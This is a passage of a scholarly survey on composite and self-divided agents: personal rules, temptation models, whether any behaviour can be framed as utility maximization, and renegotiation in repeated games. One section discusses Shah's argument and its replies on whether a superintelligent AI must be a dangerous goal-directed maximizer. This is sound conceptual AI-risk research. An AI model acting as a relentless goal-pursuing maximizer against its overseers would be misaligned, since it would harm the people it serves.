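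Bénabou and Tirole call harsh personal rules compulsive, and think misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may follow such rules. A person like this is afraid of caring too little about the future, but to an outsider he seems to care more about it than about the present. Bénabou and Tirole also find that when a person won't be able to tell later whether an excuse, such as a hard day, was genuine, he becomes more rigid if his will is strong and gives up more often if it is weak.

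Some experimental evidence suggests that people find their own rules too strict. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked subjects which of two prizes they would want if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative to cash was credit toward grocery bills, only 8% turned down the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they were afraid they would spend the cash on things like rent.

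Bénabou and Tirole also discuss a study by Colin Camerer and colleagues of New York cabdrivers, many of whom seemed to stop work once they had earned a target amount for the day. Whether such a driver goes home depends on what he has already earned that day, even when the hour and his prospects are the same, so he works longest on days when an hour of driving pays least. One proposed explanation is that the target keeps a tired driver from quitting early every day. In a later study, however, Henry Farber disputes that drivers behave this way.

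### Why the poor may be unable to punish themselves

*Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) applies Ainslie's personal rules to saving. The consumers in its model choose how much to spend and save, and their ability to borrow is limited. They have quasi-hyperbolic preferences, meaning that they discount at a constant rate between later periods but also multiply the value of everything after the present by a further factor below 1. The paper treats personal rules as subgame-perfect equilibria of a game between a consumer's successive selves. A self that keeps to its savings plan does so because of how later selves would reward or punish it.

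Overspending can serve as such a punishment. Suppose a saved dollar eventually does as much good as $1.50 spent at once, but the consumer counts all later benefits at half their value. A $20 impulse purchase is worth 20 today, while saving the $20 is worth only 15, so a lapse gains 5. Now suppose a lapse would set off a spending spree next month. Each dollar of the spree wastes 0.50, which today's self counts as 0.25, so a $20 spree is just enough to deter the lapse. The threat is credible because next month's self will be tempted to spend anyway.

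A consumer with $500 in the bank can make this threat, but one who can't borrow and would have only $10 left after the purchase can't do much further damage. Today's self would count the worst possible spree as a loss of 2.5, too little to outweigh a gain of 5.

The main result of a working paper by Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013) is about consumers who are neither so patient that they could save from any starting point nor so impatient that they never could. For these consumers, there is always a level of assets above which some personal rule supports saving without limit, and another below which no personal rule can keep them from using up all their liquid wealth. Two people with identical preferences can therefore end up one rich and the other poor, and someone who compared their spending might wrongly conclude that one was more patient. Temporary help that raised the poorer person's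 assets far enough could have permanent effects.

In the article's supplement, Bernheim and colleagues separate these history-dependent equilibria from Markov-perfect ones, in which spending depends only on the consumer's current situation. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, a lapse affects later spending only by leaving the consumer with less money. Under a personal rule, a consumer with exactly the same assets may spend differently if he has just broken the rule.

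### Experiments on linked choices

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested Ainslie's idea in 2001, in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. They used computerized auctions to find two sums of money for each subject that produced a preference reversal: the subject chose the smaller sum today over the larger one in six days, but not the smaller sum in 10 days over the larger one in 16. The subject then learned that the same offer would come up in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and faced the immediate choice again. The table shows how many switched to the larger, later sum under three conditions.

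| Condition | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| **Free:** subjects could choose differently each time | 33% |
| **Suggested:** same, but told that their first choice was the best indication of the later ones | 46% |
| **Imposed:** one choice settled all five | 84% |

The free condition is the best test of a personal rule, because nothing tied the later choices to the first. A third of the subjects still switched, which was statistically significant, though the further increase from the suggestion was not. The much larger effect in the imposed condition shows that most subjects wanted to wait if they could be sure of waiting every time, and that many didn't treat today's choice as settling the later ones.

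The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports that linking choices made people more patient in three of four experiments. One of these, by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, used the same three conditions as Kirby and Guastello's study. In both studies, subjects discounted less after the suggestion and less still when one choice determined the whole series.

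Stein and Madden point out a flaw in most of these experiments. A series of rewards adds up to more money than a single reward, and people are more patient about larger amounts. They therefore kept the totals constant. They asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting immediately and $1,000 starting later, with each sum paid at once, in three installments or in nine. They adjusted the delay until a participant found the options about equally good. Participants accepted longer delays when there were more installments, and the effect was largest with nine.

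The hyperbolic formula predicts that someone who would wait at most 100 days for a single $1,000 should accept gaps of about 153 days with three installments and 245 with nine. On average, the results did not differ significantly from these predictions, but they also weren't close enough to pass a formal test of equivalence. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 302 cigarette smokers and found that linking had a greater effect on how they valued future losses than future gains.

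Stein and Madden report two studies, with small samples, in which nonhuman animals also chose the larger, later rewards more often when a single choice delivered more rewards. They did so roughly as often as the formula predicts. Neither the animals nor Stein and Madden's participants needed a personal rule, because one choice delivered the whole series. Stein and Madden's experiment supports the arithmetic of linked choices, but the evidence on whether people treat one free choice as a precedent for others is smaller and comes mainly from the free and suggested conditions.

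Some psychologists have argued that a series can have the opposite effect. Someone who sees today's breakfast as the first of several may have the pastry now and plan to eat fruit on the other days. In Ainslie's example, today's self also likes that plan best, and it is worth 87.6. A series should therefore help only people who doubt they would follow through.

### One agent who dislikes temptation

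The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a rival explanation in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their agent is a single decision-maker who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation, and who therefore cares about which options are available as well as which one it picks. Each option x has an ordinary utility u(x) and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu is

the highest u(x) + v(x) on the menu − the highest v(x) on the menu

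For example, let fruit have a utility of 5 and a temptation value of 0, and let cake have a utility of 1 and a temptation value of 3. A menu with only fruit is worth 5, and one with only cake is worth 1. If both are available, the agent picks fruit, since 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 3. But the effort of resisting cake lowers the menu's value by 3, to 2. The agent would give up as much as 3 units of utility to keep cake out of the house, even though it wouldn't eat any. If the cake's temptation value rose to 5, the agent would eat it.

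Like Ainslie's agent, this one sometimes gives in and sometimes restricts its own options, but it has one fixed utility function over menus and never departs from its plans. Both theories predict a wish for commitment, so that wish can't distinguish them. It also isn't clear how strong the wish is. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, argued that people who expect to change their minds should accept low returns on investments that they can't sell early. He found no sign of this in American data on education and retirement accounts, and almost everyone who had these investments also had money they could easily get at. He acknowledged that tax breaks make the returns on retirement accounts hard to interpret. People whose personal rules work well would also have less need to lock their money away.

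The experiments on linked choices offer a better test. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent could become more patient in the imposed condition, because choosing for five occasions at once multiplies the long-run benefit of waiting, while only today's money is tempting. But in the free condition, today's choice has the same consequences as it would if it were the only one, so the agent should choose as before. The fact that a third of subjects switched is evidence for Ainslie's view, unless they took the announcement as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, or became more patient because they expected more money.

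Another test would compare dieters who ate the same dessert for different reasons, some on impulse and others because a host had made it specially. Any effect on appetite should be the same in both groups. If only those who ate on impulse then abandoned their diets, a personal rule would explain the difference and a fixed dislike of temptation wouldn't.

The theories also differ on what happens after someone else removes a temptation for a while. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent saves the effort of resisting and later chooses as it would have anyway. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, when others force a 40% confident person to persevere on the first day, he learns nothing about himself and doesn't try on the second. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's observation that children whose parents control them tightly grow up to use fewer internal controls. That fits their model, though parents may also be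 stricter with children who already have trouble controlling themselves.

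## The view that the answer depends on how outcomes are described

Gul and Pesendorfer can treat a dieter as a single maximizer because they let utility depend on the menu as well as on the food. The same approach works for any agent if outcomes are described in enough detail. If an outcome includes everything that has happened so far, every possible pattern of behavior fits some utility function. On this view, asking whether a composite agent is a utility maximizer is meaningless until we say what counts as an outcome.

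### A function that fits any behavior

A utility function can assign 1 to the complete history that an agent's behavior produces and 0 to every other history. Whatever the agent did, its behavior maximizes this function.

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) uses a utility function that covers both what the agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances. An action is worth 1 if the agent's policy would choose it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets 1 at every step, and any other behavior would get less in total. For two parts that play grim trigger, mutual cooperation is worth 1 until someone defects, mutual defection is worth 1 from then on, and every other joint action is worth 0.

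Even the victim of a money pump can be described as maximizing utility if outcomes are whole histories. Gustafsson's job candidate pays a dean $60 in bribes and ends up with his original contract, but some utility function ranks exactly that history highest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history an observer could record.

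Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out describing any behavior as maximizing utility over complete histories. Most of their axioms concern lotteries, and Shah points out that if every action leads to a known history, the axioms require only transitive preferences. No complete history can occur twice, so we can always rank the history the agent chose above the ones it passed up, and no later choice will contradict that ranking.

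The theorem has more content if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, because the same snapshot can recur. But Shah objects that snapshots leave out some things we are interested in. For example, whether someone kept a promise depends on what they said earlier. He also sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited to snapshots.

### Shah's argument and the replies to it

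Shah was responding to the argument that an AI much smarter than people should look to them like a maximizer of expected utility, because it could notice any exploitable inconsistency in itself that they could. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous.

Shah accepts that the agent would look like a maximizer but denies that we learn anything from this. A robot that constantly twitches maximizes some utility function over histories, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, and neither seems to have a goal. The dangers people worry about come from agents that pursue goals, so anyone arguing that an agent poses those dangers has to show that it has goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he regards this as a fact about what people build, and no coherence theorem can establish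 such a fact.

His critics mostly accept the construction and dispute how much it matters. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and having goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still pressure toward consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. That seems right for an agent that already cares about something like money. If it notices that it has been paying to trade in circles, it has a reason to stop, and it would be odd for it to conclude instead that it values the circular trades.

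Training can exert a similar pressure. If developers score a system by its results, a system that goes around in circles gets a low score, even though some utility function over histories ranks that behavior highest. Such training would remove many of the strange functions that Shah's construction allows. The argument then depends on how developers score systems, which is the sort of empirical premise that Shah says it needs.

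These replies work by making some outcomes matter more than others. In a composite agent, the obvious outcomes to use are its parts' payoffs.

### Adding the phase to the outcome

We don't need a function over complete histories for the running example. Under grim trigger, the only fact about the past that affects behavior is whether anyone has defected, so we can describe each outcome by the joint action and the phase in which it happens, cooperative or punishing. The following function fits everything the whole agent does.

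| Joint action | Payoffs of the parts | Value in the cooperative phase | Value in the punishing phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Only part 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only part 2 defects** | 0, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |

The value is the sum of the parts' payoffs in the cooperative phase and 6 minus that sum in the punishing phase, so in the punishing phase the whole acts as if it prefers its parts to do badly. Other functions would fit too, but each must give mutual defection the highest value in the last column.

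The payoffs are the same in both phases, so no function of the payoffs alone could produce this table. The function in the table also violates Harsanyi's assumption that the whole is indifferent whenever every part is. Each part cares about the phase only because it determines how the other will behave, and both would rather leave the punishing phase. The function describes the whole's behavior accurately but does not reflect what the parts want.

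Wentworth also split states to record the past, and in some of his examples the parts care about the difference between the split states. When a market's response depends on whether Alice or Bob is richer, for instance, the hidden state is a distribution of goods between the two traders. The punishing phase, by contrast, consists only of what each part expects the other to do.

The one-period penance is easier to defend. It needs three phases: an ordinary one, one in which part 1 owes a penance, and one in which part 2 owes one. The shift in weights toward the injured part then becomes a difference between phases. This function always favors at least one part, and its phases record a debt that both parts recognize.

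Someone could also keep the sum of the payoffs as the utility function and instead change which outcomes count as available. After a defection, each part expects the other to defect, so perhaps mutual cooperation isn't available and the whole is choosing the best remaining outcome. But one could defend any wasteful choice this way. Only their expectations of each other prevent the parts from cooperating, and those expectations are what we wanted to explain.

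### A game for any pattern of choice

A description of the whole as several parts with separate rankings does not automatically have more content. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) study games in which players move one at a time, see every earlier move, and never find two options equally good. They solve these games by backward induction, working out the last mover's choice first, then the previous mover's, and so on back to the start. If an option becomes unavailable, they cut off the branches that lead to it and solve the game again.

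They prove that such games can produce every choice function on a finite set of options, where a choice function is any rule that picks one option from each menu. With three options, for example, games between players who each have a ranking can produce all 24 choice functions, including the 18 that fit no single ranking.

A small game can produce a cyclic pattern. Suppose a committee's chair can approve proposal a or pass the matter to a deputy, who picks b or c. The chair ranks the proposals c, a, b from best to worst, and the deputy prefers b to c.

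| Available proposals | What the deputy would pick | What the chair does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a and b** | b | Approves a | a |
| **b and c** | b | Has to pass it on | b |
| **a and c** | c | Passes it on to get c | c |
| **a, b and c** | b | Approves a | a |

The committee picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, although no member has cyclic preferences. The chair wants c but can't trust the deputy to pick it when b is also available. In another of Bossert and Sprumont's games, the players choose one option from the full menu of three but never choose it from a menu of two.

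Bossert and Sprumont's proof begins by finding the ranking that explains as many of the agent's choices as possible. The exceptions are the menus on which the agent departs from that ranking. For the committee, the ranking a, b, c has one exception, the menu of a and c. They first show how to build a game for any choice function with a single exception.

They then handle larger numbers of exceptions one step at a time. For a choice function with several exceptions, they take two of the exceptional menus and define two new choice functions, each correcting a different one of these menus by picking what the ranking recommends there. Both new functions have fewer exceptions than the original, so the earlier steps already provide a game for each. Finally, they add a player who moves first and chooses which of the two games to play.

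On every menu except those two, both games give the original choice, so it doesn't matter which game the new player selects. On each of those two menus, one game gives the original choice and the other gives the highest-ranked option, and the new player only has to prefer the original choice. These requirements could conflict only if the same ranking placed each of two options above the other, which is impossible.

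This method can double the size of the game with each further exception, and it may assign every decision to a different player. The players needn't correspond to real parts of the agent, just as the function over histories needn't correspond to anything the agent wants. Bossert and Sprumont compare their theorem to Sonnenschein and Debreu's results on market demand, which Kirman used to argue against the idea of a representative consumer.

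Other economists have removed some of the remaining restrictions. Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, lets the players be indifferent between options and covers agents that find several options on a menu acceptable. Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, let the players' preferences vary at random and cover agents that choose randomly from each menu, with any probabilities.

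### How little a repeated game excludes

These theorems concern games played once. Rasmusen showed that patient players can produce almost any finite sequence of actions in equilibrium, so allowing rewards and punishments over time doesn't make the description of the whole as several parts rule out more behavior. The sequence can even include periods in which a player gets less than it could guarantee itself, because a large enough future reward makes up for them. He therefore thinks an economist who uses an infinitely repeated game should explain why the players would choose the proposed equilibrium over all the others.

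His result lets the required patience depend on the sequence, however. If we know the discount factor, the theory does exclude something. In the running example at δ = 0.9, no equilibrium has part 2 cooperating while part 1 defects nine times in a row. Part 2 would get 0 in each of those periods. Afterward it could average at most 2.5, because part 1 won't accept an average below 1. At the start, the whole prospect is worth at most

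2.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.97

to part 2, which can get 1 by always defecting. If δ is 0.99, the shortest run that this argument excludes is 92 periods. An observer who can adjust δ after seeing the record could explain either run.

### What gives either description content

One way to restrict both descriptions is to limit how much of the past they use. After ten periods of the prisoner's dilemma, there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or just over a million, and Shah's construction assigns values separately after each one. Grim trigger divides them all into two phases. If two phases account for a long and varied record, that is some evidence that they correspond to something real in the agent, whereas a description that adds a new phase for every surprise would fit any record.

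Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, make this idea of simplicity precise by treating a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has an action and a rule for which state comes next, given what the other player does. A strategy's complexity is its number of states. Grim trigger takes two states, and a two-period punishment takes three.

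Abreu and Rubinstein also assume that the players themselves prefer simpler machines, other things equal, which undermines grim trigger. If nobody ever defects, the punishing state is never used, so a player could get the same payoff from a one-state machine that always cooperates. The other player could then exploit it. In Abreu and Rubinstein's equilibria, each machine uses all of its states during play.

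In the running example, two such machines could defect for the first two periods and then cooperate. If either part cooperates too early or defects later, the other starts the two periods of defection again. When δ is above about 0.62, neither part can do as well with fewer states. Unlike the threats behind grim trigger, these threats would be visible, because the parts would carry out the punishment at the beginning.

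We can't decide whether to describe the whole as one maximizer or as two parts by counting states, because grim trigger needs the same two phases either way. We can tell the two descriptions apart when the menu changes, provided we have already fixed the outcomes, the payoffs and δ.

Suppose the parts have been cooperating at δ = 0.6, and someone adds the action E from the earlier example, which pays 5 against a cooperator. A single maximizer with one ranking for each phase could continue with mutual cooperation or switch to a joint action that includes E. It couldn't switch to mutual defection, because it has already ranked that below mutual cooperation in the cooperative phase. Two parts with the payoffs in the table would switch to mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium left if neither randomizes in private. So if cooperation ends and nobody uses E, that is evidence for two parts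 over a single maximizer.

A defender of the single-maximizer view could answer that cooperating when E is available is a different outcome from cooperating when it isn't. That would fit the new record, but a description that needs new values for every new menu can't predict what the agent will choose from the next one. A defender of the two-part view could explain away a failed prediction just as easily, by adding a third part or revising the payoffs.

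Bossert and Sprumont describe two ways other economists have restricted the games. Ray and Zhou fix the players and the order of moves beforehand and find conditions that the choices must then satisfy. Xu and Zhou let each option appear at only one end point of the game. With three options, this restriction allows 12 of the 24 choice functions. Six fit a ranking, and six are cyclic like the committee's. The restriction rules out the choices of the players who pick an option only from the full menu.

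We can fix the details in advance more firmly for some agents than for others. Committee members also vote in other bodies and can tell us what they want, so we can estimate their payoffs without looking at the committee's decisions. An AI system might store a utility function explicitly, and Shah expects such a function to be fairly simple and to lead to goal-directed behavior most of the time. A person's successive selves are harder to study separately, because we have to infer both what each self wants and how the selves respond to each other from the same record of choices.

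## Whether the parts abandon punishments that hurt them all

Under grim trigger, each part loses 1 in every period after a defection, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. But if the parts can talk, one could propose that they ignore the defection and cooperate again, and the other would also gain by agreeing. Once both expect this, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection, so nothing sustains cooperation.

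Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describe it as inconsistent for the parts to carry out a punishment that hurts them all. The parts agreed to cooperate because they believed that cooperation could last. It would be odd to give up that belief because one of them cheated once.

The problem already appears in a game played twice. Ray (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses these payoffs:

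| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players can get 4 each in the first round if they agree to play B in the second round when neither has cheated and C otherwise. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second. But if the players can talk between rounds, they will never choose C, because B gives them both more and neither would depart from it. Without the threat of C, nothing deters cheating in the first round, so the best they can do is play B twice, and each gets 1 less in the first round than they could have if they were unable to talk between rounds.

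Farrell and Maskin let history determine which of several arrangements the players follow, as long as no arrangement is worse for both players than another one among them. A stricter rule would say that the past should never matter, because nobody can change it, but they point out that this would rule out all threats, and with them any cooperation that depends on repetition.

### A punishment that the victim wants

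Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another. A continuation is everything the strategies prescribe after a given history. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

Grim trigger fails because its punishment gives each part 1, while continued cooperation gives each part 2. Shorter mutual punishments fail too. For example, at the start of a two-period punishment, each part can expect an average of 1 + δ², which is less than 2.

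The one-period penance, in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects, passes the test. The offender gets 0 during the penance and 2 in every later period, for an average of 2δ. The victim gets 3 and then 2, for an average of 3 − δ. At δ = 0.9 these averages are 1.8 and 2.1. The victim would refuse an offer to skip the penance, because both parts would then average 2.

The penance works whenever δ is at least 1/2, the same condition as for grim trigger, so the parts lose nothing by being able to renegotiate. In a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credit this result to Eric van Damme, who corrected their earlier claim that renegotiation would undermine cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

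The whole still has no fixed utility function over joint actions, because the penance requires it to give the injured part's utility at least twice the weight of the offender's, and the injured part is not always the same one. Renegotiation eliminates mutual defection, which maximizes no positively weighted sum of the parts' utilities. The shift in weights remains because the injured part benefits from it and will not give it up.

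The penance requires the parts to know who defected. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel see only a low price, so they can't single out an offender and must punish everyone. A price war leaves them all worse off than if they had kept restricting output, so it fails the weak test.

### Comparing one agreement with another

The weak test compares an agreement's possible continuations only with each other. Permanent defection from the first period passes because every continuation gives each part the same payoff of 1. Yet two patient parts could both do better by switching to a different agreement, cooperation backed by penance.

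Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stricter test. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both parts than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent defection fails this test when δ is at least 1/2. Cooperation with penance passes because all its continuations are efficient, so no alternative could be better for both parts.

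Farrell and Maskin find that, for patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, every efficient division that gives each player more than its minimax payoff is strongly renegotiation-proof. This includes the division that gives part 1 an average of 2.4 and part 2 only 1.2. Part 2 may prefer a more equal one, but part 1 would reject it.

In some games, no equilibrium passes the strong test, because every candidate has a continuation that some other candidate improves on. Bernheim and Ray call an agreement consistent if, whenever a chain of such improvements leads away from it, another chain leads back. Players can then refuse to switch because the alternative wouldn't last either. According to Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray found that for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma and some intermediate discount factors, only cyclic behavior is consistent.

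Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, argues instead that what players expect and find credible has to depend on what has happened, or cooperation could never get started. His criterion allows an agreement to include a punishment that hurts everyone, unless some other self-enforcing agreement would never leave the players that badly off, even at its worst. If every workable agreement needs punishments this harsh, a player who proposes to forgive has nothing credible to offer.

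Grim trigger also fails Pearce's test when δ is above 1/2, because under the penance neither part's payoff ever falls below 2δ, which is more than 1. But price wars could pass his test in a cartel that can't identify cheaters, provided no milder punishment would stop its members from cheating. So the two approaches differ in exactly the cases where the parts can't tell who is to blame.

### What happens to a part that proposes forgiveness

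All these tests assume that the parts will adopt any credible change that benefits both. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) models the negotiation itself. After each period, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan. If the other accepts, they carry it out. If the other refuses, what they do next depends on their conventions, which can keep a wasteful punishment in place.

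Suppose the parts of the running example are in a punishment phase in which they mostly defect and average 1.3 each. Part 1 could propose a return to steady cooperation, which would give them 2 each. But suppose both expect that if part 2 refuses, they will move to the lopsided arrangement that gives part 2 an average of 2.4 and part 1 an average of 1.2. Part 2 would then refuse, since 2.4 is more than 2. Part 1 foresees this and doesn't propose it, since 1.3 is more than 1.2. From the lopsided arrangement, no proposal can make both better off.

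Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding an official who exposes a bribe. The official and the briber might both gain from the deal, but neither will pursue it if the official gains more by refusing and the briber is punished for offering. In their model, a player's plea to ignore the convention just once is another proposal, and the same response deters it.

They prove that when players are patient and chances to propose are frequent, a payoff survives renegotiation if each player gets more than its minimax payoff and more than it would get in the other player's favorite outcome. In the running example, each part gets 0 in the other's favorite outcome, so renegotiation rules out no payoffs that the folk theorem allows. But if the players share a favorite outcome, they always end up there.

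This is a serious objection to the idea that capable parts will never waste anything, but it holds only if both parts know and trust a fairly elaborate convention about refusals. Two parts that simply ask each other what would be better now would go back to cooperating.

### When the punisher has too much to lose

Penance works unusually well in the prisoner's dilemma because a part does best when it exploits a cooperator. In other games, the victim may have to give something up to punish. Farrell and Maskin's main theorem gives the general condition for patient players. To deter player 1, there must be a pair of actions that gives player 2 at least its normal payoff under the agreement and gives player 1 less than its own normal payoff, even if it cheats. Deterring player 2 requires a similar pair.

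In one application, two firms choose how much to produce, with no costs and a price equal to 2 minus total output. Together they can earn at most 1. Patient firms could divide this in any way that leaves each with something, but if they can renegotiate, the division must give each firm more than 1/9.

Suppose firm 2 normally gets 8/9 and firm 1 has cheated. As punishment, firm 1 should produce nothing while firm 2 produces heavily. The more firm 2 produces, the less firm 1 could earn by ignoring the punishment, but beyond an output of 4/3 firm 2 would earn less than its usual 8/9 and would rather forgive. At that output, firm 1 can still make 1/9 by producing anyway, so an agreement that offered it less than 1/9 could not deter it from cheating. If the punishments must also be efficient, each firm needs more than 1/4. Renegotiation thus protects the weaker firm here, because a firm that already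 earns nearly all the profit gains too little from punishing.

Farrell and Maskin also describe a version of stone-scissors-paper with no usable punishment. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. Choosing at random gives each player 1/3 on average, while taking turns at winning would give each about 1/2. But holding one player's winnings down always holds the other's down at least as far. No weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium improves on 1/3 each, however patient the players are.

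Such games are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. A slight change in the payoffs is enough to give the stone-scissors-paper game such an equilibrium. The result guarantees that the agreement is efficient only at the start. The punishments that enforce it may still be wasteful compared with what the players could do, as when firm 2 floods the market.

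Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to one step in Farrell and Maskin's proof and gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. The error doesn't affect the penance, which we can check directly. But Evans and Maskin relied on the original theorem, so their result holds only if their argument also works under the new conditions.

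### Breakdowns that nobody caused

If the parts know when their relationship will end, renegotiation can make their cooperation rise and fall even though nobody misbehaves. In Ray's example, a lender earns the same interest whichever of two projects a borrower invests in, and can dictate the choice. The borrower earns more from the good project than from the bad one. Defaulting brings a fixed penalty, which is enough to make the borrower repay a small loan. To make a larger loan safe, the lender can threaten to insist on the bad project next time if the borrower defaults. Renegotiation doesn't remove this threat, because the lender loses nothing by carrying it out.

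Suppose the interest rate is 10%, the penalty is $110, and the good project returns 22 percentage points more than the bad one. In the last period, the largest safe loan is $100. In the period before, the borrower also stands to lose $22 if he defaults, so the lender can safely lend $120. By the same reasoning, the largest safe loan is $144 one period earlier and $172.80 the period before that.

Now suppose the bad project can't absorb more than $150. Insisting on it when the loan would otherwise be $172.80 would cost the lender interest and hurt the borrower. Both would want to call off the threat, so it can't support anything in the period before, and the loan in that period falls back to $100. Going further back, the same four amounts repeat. Forward in time, the loans shrink from $172.80 to $144, $120 and $100, then jump back up and shrink again, even though the projects and the parties'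 preferences never change.

A lender who slightly preferred the good project would never carry out the threat, so the example depends on exact indifference. Farrell and Maskin also report that Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna found that renegotiation-proof payoffs in long finite games are typically efficient. Cycles like this are therefore possible but probably not typical.

### Payments between the parts

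The bargaining view allowed the parts to compensate each other, but assumed that they would keep their promises. Payments can also help when only repetition sustains cooperation. If the parts of the running example can hand each other something they both value, they no longer need the penance. Suppose a part that defects must pay the other a fine of 2 at the start of the next period, after which both cooperate. The offender nets 0 in that period, just as in the penance, but the victim gets 4 instead of 3.

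If the offender refuses to pay the fine, both parts defect for one period and the fine remains due. Refusing gives the offender 1 instead of 0 now, and 0 instead of 2 in the next period, so the offender pays the fine if δ is at least 1/2. As long as it does, the parts cooperate in every period, including the one after a defection, and past play affects only who pays whom.

In this case, the whole is very close to being a single maximizer. It always chooses the joint action with the highest total payoff, measured in whatever the parts pay each other with. The payments also provide a common unit for comparing one part's gains with another's losses, which the parts' utility functions lacked.

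Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that this holds fairly generally for relational contracts between parties who value money in proportion to its amount. If they can sustain a given total payoff, they can do so with a stationary contract, whose terms stay the same from period to period, because they can settle up with a payment now instead of promising someone better treatment later. Susanne Goldlücke and Sebastian Kranz (2013) studied agreements of this kind in two-player games where the players see each other's actions, and extended the analysis to agreements that survive renegotiation. In the organization that Li and colleagues modeled, by contrast, the principal couldn't pay her agent for honesty and had to reward him with future power, so the organization's choices drifted.

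Payments can't eliminate waste. If each part cooperated in every period no matter what had happened, the other could refuse all fines, always defect, and be sure of getting 3 per period. But together they produce at most 4 per period, so no agreement can give both of them 3. Some refusals must therefore lead to waste. In the scheme above, the waste is the period of mutual defection after an unpaid fine, and at that point both parts would still prefer a late payment.

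Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, construct a more careful scheme that is strongly renegotiation-proof. The players must be patient, and each must receive, in every period, an amount of the transferable good worth more than three times the largest gap between any payoff in the game and the player's minimax payoff. All strongly renegotiation-proof payoffs then come close to full efficiency as δ approaches 1, although every such equilibrium still has some inefficient continuations. If the players are patient enough, any efficient division of the total that gives each player more than its minimax payoff is possible, so the theory does not determine how they divide it.

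There is also a limit on which joint actions the parts can sustain. With payments, they can pool their incentives, because a part with little temptation can pay one with a lot. What matters is then the sum of the gains that the parts could make by cheating. They can sustain a joint action in every period if

total gain from cheating ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (total payoff − total of the minimax payoffs)

For mutual cooperation, the gains add up to 2, the total payoff is 4 and the minimax payoffs add up to 2, so δ must be at least 1/2. Adding action E, which yields 5 against a cooperator, raises the sum of the gains to 6. At δ = 0.6, the right-hand side is 3, so, as without payments, mutual defection is the only joint action the parts can sustain without randomizing.

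So even with payments, the whole violates property α. Adding a temptation doesn't change its utility function, but it does change which outcomes the parts can enforce. An observer could predict the choice from the total payoffs and this constraint together, but not from the total payoffs alone.

### What could serve as payment inside an agent

For this to work, each part must value the payment, be able to hand it over after misbehaving, and have enough of it. In the running example, the largest such gap is 2, so Baliga and Evans's condition would require more than 6 units per part in every period. Committee members could use budgets or staff time as the payment. The components of an AI system could use computing time, if their objectives gave them a use for more of it.

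Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, study a government and lenders who interact only through payments. The government has an uncertain income, borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, and no court can force it to repay. The only punishments in the model are renegotiation-proof changes in future payments.

In most composite agents, the thing parts can trade is likely to be influence over later decisions. But when a part gives up influence, it changes what the whole will choose, so the problem of shifting weights returns. A part can also run out of influence, as did the managers at Sears who could no longer overrule the catalog.

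A person's successive selves are in a worse position. Today's self can leave money or finished work to tomorrow's self, but tomorrow's self can't send anything back. A self that lapses no longer exists when the fine for its lapse falls due.

### One person who can start again

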